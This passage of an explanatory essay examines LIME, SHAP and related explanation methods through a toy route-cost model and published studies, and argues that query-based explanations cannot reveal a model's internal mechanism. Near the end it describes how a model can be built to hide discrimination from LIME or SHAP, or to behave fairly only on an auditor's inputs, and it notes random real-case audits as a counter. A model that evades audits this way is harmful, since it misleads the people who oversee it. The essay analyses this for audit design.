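1. Make several thousand altered copies of the input.
2. Run the model on each copy and record its output.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original.
4. Select K features with the Lasso (a form of regression that sets small coefficients to zero), then fit a linear model to those features by weighted least squares.
5. Report the coefficients.

LIME alters text by deleting random words, so each coefficient estimates the effect of a word's presence. It alters an image by dividing it into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels, and greying out random patches.

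Tabular data is harder to perturb, because there is no obvious way to delete a value such as age. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes how the standard software handles this. The software divides each numerical feature into four bins with equal shares of the data. For each perturbed copy, it picks a random bin for every feature and draws a value from that bin. The surrogate's features record whether each value falls in the same bin as the original, so a coefficient applies to a condition such as "age is between 37 and 48", not to age itself.

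Local surrogate explanations can expose serious faults in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that separated online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, LIME gave high weights to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On a new collection of websites about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%.

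Ribeiro and colleagues also built a deliberately bad classifier that labelled an animal a wolf if there was snow in the picture and a husky otherwise. Before seeing any explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted it, and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. This was a favourable test, because snow occupies definite patches of a picture. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a model which labels every sepia photograph "retro" can't be explained by which patches are present. They also note that if a model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no linear surrogate that fits it, although one can measure and report how well a surrogate fits the samples.

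"Why Should I Trust You?" proposes showing users a small set of explained cases to give them a view of the whole model. A greedy procedure picks cases whose explanations together cover the most important features with little repetition.

### The route model at two inputs

The route model is small enough that we don't need random sampling. We can take an input and its neighbours one step away, weight them equally, and fit a constant plus a coefficient for each cost.

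At (2, 4), the neighbours are (1, 4), (3, 4) and (2, 3), because no cost exceeds 4. The model returns 2 for the input itself and 1, 3 and 2 for the neighbours. Each output equals a, so the fit is exact, with a coefficient of 1 for a and 0 for b.

At (3, 3), there are four neighbours, and the best fit is −0.4 + 0.5a + 0.5b:

| Input (a, b) | (3, 3) | (2, 3) | (4, 3) | (3, 2) | (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
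| Route model | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Linear fit | 2.6 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 3.1 |

The fit explains about 83% of the variation in the outputs (R² = 0.83). Its coefficients average two different effects, since lowering a by one lowers the output by one, but raising it by one does nothing. The imperfect R² is at least a sign that the model isn't linear here.

There is no such warning at (2, 4). The explanation "the output is a" is faithful in its neighbourhood, and a traveller could safely use it to predict the effect of a small change in price. But it doesn't show that the model is comparing two routes. More samples or a better-fitting surrogate wouldn't help, because the fit already has no error.

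### Width, bins and chance

If we keep the input (2, 4) but give equal weight to all 16 pairs, the coefficients change from 1 and 0 to 0.5 and 0.5, and R² is 0.73. Equal weighting is the extreme case of a wide kernel. As the kernel widens, the surrogate goes from giving the local slope to giving a rough summary of the whole model. Both fits are correct least-squares solutions, so the data don't determine which one to show.

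Binning changes the answer even more. If we use the standard method for tables and treat each cost as its own bin, the surrogate's two features become "a is 2" and "b is 4". With equal weights on all 16 pairs, their coefficients are −0.17 and 0.83, and LIME's usual weights only change them to about −0.2 and 0.8. Route b now seems to matter more than route a, and the coefficient for a is negative even though raising a from 2 to 3 would raise the output.

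This is because a binned coefficient compares output levels rather than measuring a slope. The average output is 1.75 when a is 2, and 1.92 over the other three values of a, which are mostly higher, so a cost of 2 lowers the output slightly relative to the other costs. Someone who read the negative coefficient as a slope would get the effect of a price rise backwards.

Garreau and von Luxburg give a formula for such coefficients when the kernel is very wide. With p bins per feature, the coefficient is p/(p − 1) times the result of taking the average output with the feature in its present bin and subtracting the average output overall. For "a is 2", this is 4/3 × (1.75 − 1.875) = −0.17. Since 1.75 is also the height of the partial dependence curve at a = 2, the LIME coefficient in this limit is one point of that curve, centred and rescaled. LIME also shares the curve's weakness, because it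 samples each feature independently and so queries combinations that may never occur.

*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyses LIME on linear models, where the right answer is known. The analysis uses a slightly simplified version of the method and assumes normally distributed data. With enough samples, each coefficient settles near the product of the model's true slope for that feature and a factor that depends on the kernel width, the edges of the bin and the input's position. A feature that the model ignores has a slope of zero, so its coefficient settles near zero.

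The multiplying factor can distort the coefficients. In one test by Garreau and von Luxburg, the model was 10x₁ − 10x₂ and ignored eight other features. With a kernel width of 1, LIME picked out the right two features but gave them coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, although their slopes are equally steep. When the width was reduced to 0.53, the second coefficient vanished but the first did not.

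The route example shows why. For a linear model, a binned coefficient compares the average output inside the input's bin with the weighted average outside it. If the samples outside are mostly lower, a feature that raises the output gets a positive coefficient, but if they are mostly higher, it gets a negative one, as with "a is 2". At some width in between, the two averages can be equal, and the feature drops out of the explanation. Garreau and von Luxburg had no principled way to choose the width. They also found that the surrogate's prediction for the input it explains is usually somewhat wrong.

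Their analysis of the standard software reached similar conclusions about linear models. It also showed that the explanation depends only on which bins the input's features fall into. If a bin edge lies at age 37, two otherwise identical people aged 38 and 47 in the same bin get the same explanation apart from sampling noise, while people aged 36 and 38 may get completely different ones. They also found artefacts that could mislead a reader when the model is a decision tree or another model that divides the inputs into boxes.

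Results for text and images are more encouraging, though they also concern simple cases. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) finds that LIME gives meaningful explanations for linear models and simple decision trees. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) shows that, for smooth models, the coefficient LIME gives an image patch resembles the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients, a measure that adds up the model's slopes between a blank image and the actual one. Software normally computes these slopes from a network's weights, but LIME can approximate their sum using only queries because the slopes depend only on the function the model computes, however it is implemented.

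The altered copies are random, so running LIME again with a different seed gives somewhat different coefficients. More samples reduce the difference, but it may take many. *GLIME* (2023) proves an upper bound on the number of samples needed for stable coefficients. The bound grows at least sixteenfold with each extra feature in the surrogate, and exponentially as the kernel narrows. It covers the worst case, so many explanations will stabilise with far fewer samples. Still, a narrower kernel makes an explanation noisier as well as more local.

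### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), the best-known relative of LIME, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP takes the difference between the model's output for one input and its average output, and divides it among the features. In an example from *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the average patient's predicted risk is 10% and one patient's is 15%. The difference of five percentage points might consist of 2 for age, 4 for blood pressure and −1 for current medication.

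The division follows a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, for sharing a team's earnings among its members. Imagine that we learn the features' values one at a time. Before we know a feature, we average the model's output over its possible values. Each feature gets the change in the expected output at the moment we learn it, averaged over every order in which we could have learned the features. In symbols, with M features,

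φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature j, and v(S) is the expected output when we know only the features in S.

For the route model at (2, 4), with all 16 pairs equally likely, the expected output is 1.875 if we know neither cost, 1.75 if we know only a, 2.5 if we know only b, and 2 if we know both. If we learn a first, a gets −0.125 and b gets 0.25. If we learn b first, b gets 0.625 and a gets −0.5. The averages are −0.3125 for a and 0.4375 for b, which add up to 0.125, the difference between the output and its average.

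That makes four explanations of a single answer:

| Explanation of the output at (2, 4) | a | b | What the numbers measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear fit, neighbours one step away | 1 | 0 | Slope close to the input |
| Linear fit, all 16 pairs | 0.5 | 0.5 | Average slope over the grid |
| LIME with bins, all pairs weighted equally | −0.17 | 0.83 | This value against the other values |
| SHAP | −0.31 | 0.44 | Share of the gap from the average output |

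These differ because each measures something different about the same 16 outputs. None involves sampling error or an arithmetic mistake.

Lundberg and Lee showed that SHAP is closely related to LIME. Both describe an output as a constant plus a contribution from each feature that is present. Lundberg and Lee require that the contributions add up to the output, that a missing feature contributes nothing, and that a feature's contribution never falls when the model changes so as to rely on it at least as much as before. Only the Shapley values meet all three conditions. One can calculate them with LIME's own regression by dropping the complexity penalty and weighting a copy in which k of the M features are present by

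(M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from M. The weight is infinite when all the features are present or none are, which forces the surrogate to be exact in both cases. LIME gives most weight to copies that keep nearly everything, but this formula gives just as much weight to copies that keep almost nothing. The method is called KernelSHAP. Its weights make a real difference: *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that they divide nonlinear effects among features quite differently from LIME's. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) treats KernelSHAP as one member of a family whose members differ in the type of surrogate, the way they alter the input and the error they minimise.

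The proof that Shapley values are unique settles how to divide the gap only once someone has defined what it means not to know a feature. Lundberg and Lee define this using the values the feature would probably take, given the known features. To make the calculation practical, they often assume that the features are independent, which brings back the impossible combinations. The number of terms in the exact calculation also doubles with each extra feature, so KernelSHAP usually works with a sample. Lundberg and Lee found a much faster exact method for models that return the largest of their inputs. With the signs reversed, it would suit a route model with many routes, but using it would require already knowing that the model takes a minimum.

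### Noise and regions: two studies from 2026

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, tested how much the two methods are affected by grouping ages into bins, a routine decision about data. Patel trained a random forest on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Without changing the forest, Patel then replaced each input age with the midpoint of its bin, using 3, 5 or 10 bins and two ways of setting their edges. Patel explained the predictions for the same 120 people in all six conditions and compared the results with explanations based on exact ages.

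The most useful part of the study is its control, in which Patel first ran each method several times with exact ages and different seeds to measure how much the explanations varied by chance. Age's share of the total attribution varied about five times as much with LIME as with KernelSHAP. Binning the ages then changed that share by more than the method's own chance variation in all six conditions for KernelSHAP, but in only one for LIME. When Patel compared raw coefficients instead, LIME's change exceeded its chance variation in two conditions. All of these LIME changes occurred with three bins. An analyst who compared one LIME run before binning with one after it could easily mistake chance variation for an effect of the binning.

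SHAP's larger response doesn't prove that it is less reliable than LIME. The forest did receive different ages, and SHAP values have to add up to its output, whereas the constant in LIME's formula can absorb a change. Patel also gave the two methods different numbers of queries. The order of the features hardly changed, and the top three typically stayed the same in every condition, so the changes matter less to someone who wants only a shortlist than to someone who relies on the sizes. LIME's surrogates fitted rather loosely throughout, with a median R² of about 0.55. This rose to 0.62 when Patel turned on the software's standard binning, which was off in the main experiment.

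Amoukou and Brunel (2026) argue in *Regional Explanations* that LIME and Shapley values can credit features the model doesn't use for the input being explained. Suppose a model returns x₁ + x₂ when x₆ is zero or less, and x₃ + x₄ otherwise. For an input with negative x₆, the model doesn't use x₃ or x₄, so they argue that neither should get any credit. Shapley values give them some because the calculation includes cases in which x₆ is unknown and the other formula might apply. LIME's neighbourhood can also include points where the other formula applies. In 50 runs with independent features, the two features in the active formula made up an average of 53% of LIME's top two and 41% of the Shapley top two. A method that uses one ranking for the whole data set scored 50%.

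Their alternative, R-LOCO, looks for regions where the same features matter. It trains one model with all the features and others that each lack one feature, and records how much each omission increases the error for every data point. It then groups points with similar patterns and gives each point the average importances of its group. R-LOCO scored 97% on the same test. On a harder model with interactions it fell to 67%, against 44% for both LIME and Shapley values. Amoukou and Brunel also show that it fails on a model that returns x₂ or −x₂ depending on the sign of x₁. The squared errors are the same for positive and negative x₁, so the grouping can't separate the two regions unless it also uses the direction of the errors.

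The test is fair if the goal is to find which features the active formula uses. It is less fair as a test of SHAP, which is meant to explain why an output differs from the average. At (2, 4), SHAP gives route b a contribution of 0.44, although a small change in b has no effect. That number would mislead a traveller deciding which price to negotiate. But if b had been 1, the output would have been 1, so the high cost of route b is part of why this trip costs more than average.

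### Explaining a language model's answer

Researchers have adapted LIME to many other kinds of model and data. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of the variants, cites versions for graph neural networks, survival models and health data recorded over time. Language models need a larger change because they output text, while a linear surrogate has to predict a number.

*Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025) describes gSMILE, a method that measures how much a model's answer changes when words are left out of the prompt. gSMILE submits many such shortened prompts to the model and scores each by the Wasserstein distance between the new answers and the original ones. This distance is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, and here it measures a change in meaning. gSMILE then fits a linear surrogate that predicts the score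 from the words present, giving more weight to prompts closer in meaning to the original. It colours each word of the original prompt by the size of its coefficient.

Dehghani applied this to GPT-3.5, LLaMA 3.1 and Claude 3.5, and to models that edit pictures from text instructions. For the instruction "Transform the weather to make it snowing", the edited pictures showed snow when "snowing" was kept and not when it was removed, so the word has a large influence on the result.

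A large coefficient therefore means that the answer changes a lot when the word is missing, but it doesn't show how the answer changes or whether it gets better or worse. Some of the change may occur because removing words can make a prompt ungrammatical and unlike anything a user would type. A language model may also answer the same prompt differently each time, which adds to the noise from randomly choosing which words to remove. Dehghani checks for this noise by repeating the analysis of the prompt "What is the meaning of life?" and comparing the coefficients.

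The thesis says the coloured prompts highlight "reasoning pathways" as well as influential words, and sets one beside a diagram that researchers at Anthropic made by tracing a model's internal computation. The coloured prompt shows only a number for each word, with no intermediate steps. Suppose someone tells a language model the costs of two routes and asks for the cost of the cheaper one. Leaving out "cheaper" or one of the costs would probably change the answer, so those words would get large coefficients whether the model compared the costs or recalled the answer from a similar question in its training data.

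## How well these explanations describe what a model does

It is easier to test whether an explanation method describes a model's behaviour accurately than whether it shows how the model works, because anyone with query access can compare the explanation with the model's outputs.

### Ways to test an explanation

The most direct test of an explanation is its fidelity, or how closely it reproduces the model's outputs. The R² of a LIME surrogate is a fidelity score. For the route model, R² was 1 at (2, 4) and 0.83 at (3, 3), so fidelity can differ between inputs.

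Stability is how little an explanation changes when someone runs the method again, alters the input slightly or retrains the model. LIME samples randomly, so its explanations change between runs. Stability alone doesn't make an explanation good, since a method that always named the same feature would be perfectly stable. Stability can also conflict with fidelity. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are collinear, meaning that they carry nearly the same information, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. For example, in the version of the route data where both costs are always equal, one training run might produce a model that returns a, and another a model that returns b. A faithful ranking puts a first for one model and b first for the other, so it isn't stable. A ranking that declares a tie avoids this problem but isn't complete.

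People also check whether different methods agree, but this is weak evidence either way. The four explanations of the output at (2, 4) disagreed, although none of them was wrong.

Researchers also test explanations by giving them to people. In some tests, they measure whether an explanation helps people predict the model's outputs, a property called simulatability. In others, they plant a flaw in the model and see whether people can use the explanation to find it.

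### Rebuilding a model from its explanation

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, replaced the person in a simulatability test with a fixed calculation. If an explanation describes how each feature affects the output, adding up the effects should reproduce the model's predictions. For each data point, they took the model's average output and added the value of each feature's centred curve at that point. They computed R² between these rebuilt predictions and the model's own on data not used to produce the explanation.

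With all 16 pairs as data, the route model's average output is 1.875, and each cost has the PD curve 1, 1.75, 2.25, 2.5. The rebuilt prediction at (2, 4) is 1.75 + 2.5 − 1.875 = 2.375, but the model returns 2. At (1, 1) it is 0.125 instead of 1. Over the whole grid, R² is 0.76. Selbæk and Hammer prove that when features are independent, as they are here, the sum of the PD curves is the best approximation among all sums of single-feature curves. The missing 24% of the variation is therefore due to the interaction between the two costs.

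PD and ALE produce curves, but LIME and SHAP produce numbers for one input at a time. To get curves from LIME and SHAP, Selbæk and Hammer applied each method to many training rows, sorted the rows into up to 20 bins by the feature's value, and averaged the feature's contributions in each bin. For LIME, a feature's contribution is its local slope times the difference between its value and its average value.

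They tested the methods on 13 real tabular data sets, including wine ratings, spam and house prices, and on nine synthetic designs. For each they trained a random forest, a boosted tree model, a small neural network and a support vector machine. These are the average scores on the real data:

| Source of the curves | R², curves added as they are | R², each curve rescaled to fit |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 |
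| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 |
| PD | 0.702 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 |
| No explanation method | not reported | 0.781 |

The scores depend on the values in the curves. When Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the values along each PD curve, the PD score fell from 0.702 to −0.654, which is much worse than always predicting the average.

The last row of the table is a control. Selbæk and Hammer sorted the model's outputs into bins by each feature's value and averaged each bin, which gives the M plots described earlier. They then rescaled these curves to fit. They say this control does worse than every explanation method, but they compared it only with PD, ALE and SHAP, and LIME's rescaled score of 0.762 is lower than the control's. ALE's lead over the control could also be due to chance (p = 0.08). On this test, the explanation methods add rather little to plain averages of the outputs.

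SHAP ranks above PD mostly because of the size of its curves rather than their shape. Its lead is 0.096 when the curves are added as they are, but only 0.018 after rescaling. LIME gains most from rescaling because its software shrinks the coefficients. PD and ALE are too close to rank. SHAP did slightly worse than PD in all five synthetic designs with independent features, as the theory predicts, so its lead on real data seems to depend on correlations between features.

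A large change in score after rescaling can be a warning sign. When the features were independent, rescaling changed PD's score by at most 0.4% for three of the four model types. When Selbæk and Hammer set the correlation to 0.85, rescaling raised the score by 59% for the neural network and 3.9% for the random forest. They suspect that smooth models extrapolate badly to the unusual combinations of features that PD requires, which distorts the size of the curves, but they didn't test this.

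On the classification tasks, Selbæk and Hammer also measured how well the rebuilt predictors recovered the real outcomes, using the area under the ROC curve (the chance that a predictor scores a random positive case above a random negative one). The original models averaged 0.917, the predictor rebuilt from SHAP reached 0.895, and a simple additive model fitted directly to the outcomes reached 0.900. They take this as support for using an accurate black box together with explanations, since the explanations lose little. But the additive model scores about as well as the rebuilt predictor and needs no separate explanation. The black box mostly adds interactions, which the curves leave out.

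The study has other limits, most of which Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge. They didn't vary the number of bins. They dropped one data set because PD failed so badly on one model that the result dominated the averages, and leaving it out makes PD look safer than it is. The score measures how much information a set of curves contains, but not whether a person can understand forty of them. Selbæk and Hammer also warn that for regression models the standard LIME software stores its coefficients under two labels with opposite signs, and that using the obvious label reverses every explanation.

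The researchers also tested other quality measures by adding noise to explanations and checking whether each measure scored the original higher than the noisy version. Their own measure did so 97% of the time, and an established one, faithfulness correlation, did so 98% of the time. Two measures that give higher scores to explanations concentrated on few features did so only about a third of the time, because noise tends to make a few features stand out. A good score on an explanation benchmark may therefore mean very little unless someone has checked the measure in this way.

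### What attributions leave undetermined

An average score over a data set doesn't show whether an explanation can answer a question about one person, such as whether an applicant's predicted risk would rise or fall if her income went up a little. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) examines whether attributions, which give one number per feature for one input, can answer such questions.

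Their main theorem concerns attribution methods with two properties. A method is complete, in a different sense from a complete ranking, if the attributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output over some baseline data:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Integrated gradients are the sums of slopes that LIME approximates on images.

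The argument then goes as follows.

1. Choose an input, a feature and a small range around the feature's present value. The user wants to distinguish two possible behaviours within that range, such as a rising output and a falling one.
2. Assume that the feature is continuous and that some of the baseline data lie outside the range.
3. Assume that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine either behaviour inside the range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.
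4. For any behaviour inside the range and any number φ, there is then a model in the class that behaves that way and gives the feature the attribution φ. One constructs it by adjusting the model outside the range until the attribution comes out right.
5. So there is a rising model and a falling model with the same attribution for that feature, and a user who sees only the attributions can't tell them apart.

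Bilodeau and colleagues state the conclusion in terms of a user who must decide between the two behaviours. Let specificity be her chance of recognising a rising model and sensitivity her chance of recognising a falling one, each taken for the worst model of its kind. Whatever rule she uses to interpret the attributions,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so she has no guarantee of doing better than that.

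The construction is easy to see with only one feature. Suppose that feature is a cost, a, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 4. One model returns a and another returns 4 − a. Both return 2 when a = 2, and both have an average output of 2, so any complete method gives a an attribution of zero in both cases, even though the first model's output rises with a and the second's falls. If we raise the first model's output only where a is above 3, its average output increases and the attribution at a = 2 becomes negative, although the model hasn't changed near 2.

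The route model has too few inputs to satisfy the assumptions, but it illustrates the same confusion. At (2, 4), SHAP attributes −0.31 to the input *a*, even though raising *a* from 2 to 3 would increase the output by 1.

The theorem covers SHAP and integrated gradients. It does not cover partial dependence, ICE, ALE or LIME, though Bilodeau and colleagues include LIME in their experiments. The user can answer her question for one feature with an ICE curve, because it is drawn for her alone. Partial dependence and ALE curves average over many people, so they may be wrong about her.

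It is also a worst-case result, and training might never produce the models used in the proof. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for a family of simple one-feature curves, the sign of a complete and linear attribution does not match the direction of the slope for between a quarter and a half of the models. They also trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image data sets, and used attributions to guess whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. LIME and two slope-based methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to random guessing on images.

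The information is lost because these methods compress the model's behaviour into one number per feature, not because they can only query the model. The theorem also covers integrated gradients, which normally use slopes computed from the model's weights. More queries can recover the lost information. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 model runs are enough to check whether a reasonably smooth model responds to a small change in ten watermark pixels. That test would never give a false alarm and would detect real sensitivity over 90% of the time. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together, so this works only for fairly narrow questions.

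Other theorems support similar conclusions under different assumptions. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation informative if it narrows down the functions the model could plausibly be computing. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, and slopes are uninformative if it could be any differentiable function. The paper also derives conditions under which such methods become informative, which amount to knowing beforehand that the model is fairly simple. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions if the features are correlated, and proposes giving credit to groups of features instead.

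### Flaws that nobody suspects

In the wolf and husky experiment, the snow that LIME highlighted was in plain view, and nearly half the students had mentioned it before seeing any explanation. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines whether explanations help someone who doesn't know what the flaw is.

Researchers planted flaws in networks that estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade knee arthritis or identify dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images for one class, so that the network learned to associate the mark with that class. To confirm this, they added the mark to other images and counted a network as flawed if it switched its answer to that class more than 85% of the time.

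They tested four kinds of gradient-based heat map, a method that measures reliance on concepts chosen by the user, and a method that finds influential training images. They did not test LIME, PD, ICE or ALE. When an image contained the tag, the heat maps usually highlighted it for flawed networks, but they often did so for sound networks too. Blur was hard to detect even for someone looking for it.

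Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people how willing they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. People who had not been warned about possible flaws gave the flawed classifier a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds tested. The explanations seem to have made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier. Among people who had been warned, only those who used the concept method rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

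Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, found that explanations can contain evidence of a flaw even when people don't see that evidence. For each type of flaw, they trained 100 flawed and 100 sound networks on small synthetic pictures of shapes. They then trained a classifier on the explanations of 70 networks of each kind and tested whether it could identify the flawed ones among the rest. With heat maps, it was right 72% to 83% of the time on one set of pictures and at least 98% of the time on the other. On the second set, it succeeded even with pictures from unaffected classes that didn't contain the planted mark, although their heat maps showed nothing a person would notice.

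This shows that part of the difficulty is how people read explanations. It does not quite show that explanations can reveal an unknown flaw, because the classifier learned from dozens of networks that had the same flaw and were labelled as flawed. An auditor with one suspicious model has no such collection.

An auditor who already suspects that a model relies on the hospital tag hardly needs an explanation method. She can add the tag to some images and see whether the model's answers change, as Adebayo and colleagues did to confirm that their networks were flawed. This test requires only queries and gives a much clearer result than a heat map.

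Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, report that someone can build a model so that its LIME or SHAP explanations conceal discrimination. None of the experiments above involved a developer trying to hide anything.

### Where the methods remain useful

Oh (2024), in *Position*, defends post-hoc explanations as a source of scientific knowledge. Like Lipton, Oh compares them to the reasons people give after the fact, and points out that experts who give such reasons can still be reliable. Oh argues that scientists can learn from an explanation without knowing the model's full mechanism, provided they treat the explanation as approximate and test what it suggests against evidence.

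A case that Bilodeau and colleagues criticise shows why that condition matters. Researchers studying cancer trials used Shapley values to judge which eligibility rules affect a trial's measured result, and concluded that rules with values near zero had no effect. The theorem gives good reason not to draw that conclusion from the values alone. But the values might still help researchers decide which rules to examine first. They could then drop a rule, recalculate the result and see whether it changes.

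Oh's defence seems right on these terms, though it means that the explanation supplies hypotheses and the test has to justify them. The defence also concerns knowledge of the world more than knowledge of the model. An explanation might lead a biologist to a real cause of disease even if it misdescribes the network she trained.

People who want to learn about the model itself get the most from these methods when they already have firm expectations to compare it with. Suppose a bank expects predicted risk never to fall as missed payments increase. If some ICE curves fall, the bank has found a real feature of the model's behaviour, because every point on an ICE curve is an actual output of the model. The bank still has to check whether those points describe realistic customers. LIME was useful in a similar way for the classifier of posts about religion, because anyone could see that the word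 "Posting" should not count as evidence of atheism.

Attributions can also produce a shortlist of features worth investigating, but they are a poor basis for telling a refused applicant what to change. A bank can test a proposed change by editing her application and running the model again, which takes a single query.

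## Why programs that behave alike get the same explanation

When a bank edits an application and runs its model again, it learns the model's new answer but not how the model reached it. If a program that works differently would give the same answers to every query, neither more queries nor a better summary of the results can show how the model works.

### The proof

Suppose two programs, P and Q, compute the same function f. We apply the same model-agnostic method to both, with the same data set, random seed and settings (such as the grid of a PD curve or LIME's kernel width).

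1. The first input depends only on the data, the seed and the settings. These are the same in both runs, so the first input is the same.
2. P and Q return the same output for it, because they compute the same function.
3. The next input can depend on the data, the seed, the settings and the output just received. All of these are the same in both runs, so the next input is the same, and so is the next output.
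4. By repeating step 3, we find that both runs produce the same complete list of inputs and outputs.
5. The explanation depends only on this list and on the data, the seed and the settings. P and Q therefore get the same explanation.

PD, ICE, ALE and LIME choose all their inputs before running the model, so the proof for them doesn't need step 3. The proof also covers methods that use earlier outputs to choose the next input. Combining several methods doesn't help, because the combination is just one method with a longer list of queries.

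At a = 2, the route model's PD curve is the average of four outputs. Program 1 scores the two routes four times, Program 2 reads four cells of its table, and Program 3 evaluates its formula four times. All three give the same average, 1.75. They also give the same result for every other PD, ICE, ALE and LIME figure for the route model, because we could calculate all of them from the grid of 16 answers without knowing which program produced it.

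The proof requires the data, seed and settings to be the same for both programs. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) states this condition explicitly for a method that also uses assumptions about which features cause which. The comparison holds those assumptions fixed and varies only the model. Since LIME's coefficients vary with the seed, a difference between two LIME explanations made with different seeds doesn't show that the programs differ. If the models give random answers, as language models often do, P and Q must have the same probability of giving any particular answer to a given input. Their explanations then have the same probabilities too, although two runs may differ.

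### A table of the answers

For the proof to hold, P and Q only have to agree on the N inputs that the explanation method queries. A table that stores the original model's answers to those N queries therefore gets exactly the same explanation as the model, whatever it returns for other inputs.

The linear fit for the route model at (2, 4) used only that input and its three neighbours. A table with the right answers for these four pairs and zero everywhere else would get the same fit, although it would be wrong for the other 12 pairs. A program that always returns a and never uses b would also get the same fit.

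The tables needed for real explanations are larger, but an ordinary computer can easily store them:

| Explanation | Number of queries |
|---|---|
| LIME with 5,000 altered copies | 5,000 |
| ALE curve, 1,000 data points | 2,000 |
| PD curve, 1,000 data points and 20 values | 20,000 |
| PD curve, 30,162 people and 20 values | 603,240 |
| PD surface, 30,162 people and a 20 × 20 grid | 12,064,800 |

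The last two rows use the size of Apley's census data. The table can be smaller if many of the queries repeat the same input. For example, a PD curve for the route model takes 64 queries if the data are all 16 pairs, but those queries use only 16 different inputs.

Popoola and Sheppard use the finite version to argue that an explanation method with only query access can't certify that a model treats groups fairly, however good the algorithms become. They describe a model that behaves like a fair model on the inputs the method uses but like an unfair one on the cases it is used on in practice. The method can't distinguish this model from the fair one.

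That is right if a certificate has to cover inputs that nobody has tried. But the deception only works if the model can distinguish the auditor's inputs from ordinary ones. PD and LIME make this easier because they often combine features in ways that never occur in practice. If the auditor instead runs the model on randomly chosen real cases, she sees its ordinary behaviour. She still can't rule out rare exceptions, but she can estimate how common they might be.

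### Why a perfect surrogate doesn't help

A more accurate surrogate wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because even one that computes f exactly could use different steps from the model's. For example, Program 1 would be a perfect surrogate for Program 2, although Program 2 doesn't compare routes.

The model's program determines its function f, and f determines the explanation once we fix the data, seed and settings. The explanation therefore can't contain information about the program that is missing from f. It usually loses some information about f as well. For example, the partial dependence curves of the two costs leave out their interaction. A less accurate surrogate also contains less information about f, without containing any more about the program.

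Some designers of explanation methods want this invariance. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) propose "implementation invariance" as a requirement for attribution methods. It requires that functionally equivalent networks, which give equal outputs for all inputs, always get identical attributions. They reason that an attribution assigns credit for the output to the input features, and that how the network is built is not part of this task. Training may also reach different sets of weights that compute the same function, perhaps because of different random starting values, and they think the attributions should not depend on which set it reached.

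Sundararajan and colleagues introduced integrated gradients, which meet this requirement. The proof therefore also applies to them, even when software uses the network's weights to compute them.

Sundararajan and colleagues also use the route function as an example. If the two costs rise from 0 and 0 to 1 and 3, the output, which is the lower cost, rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the cost that rises to 1, because that cost stays lower when both rise in proportion. A Shapley calculation gives each cost half, because the output stays at 0 until both costs have risen. They find it somewhat subjective which answer to prefer. Although the two methods give different answers for this function, each would give the same answer for all three route programs.

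Other methods that read a network's internals do give different explanations for networks with the same outputs. One is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the output and passes credit back through the network one layer at a time. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) tested a common form of LRP on an image classifier with parts of the picture disconnected from the output. The researchers added neurons whose effects cancelled out in the next layer, so the outputs stayed the same. LRP then moved nearly all the credit to the disconnected parts.

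LRP's explanation changed because the program had changed, so the proof doesn't cover LRP. But the new explanation was worse, because it credited parts of the picture that had no effect. To find out whether a model searches, a method has to respond specifically to the difference between searching and not searching, rather than to just any difference between programs.

### Mistaking a sensible curve for a goal

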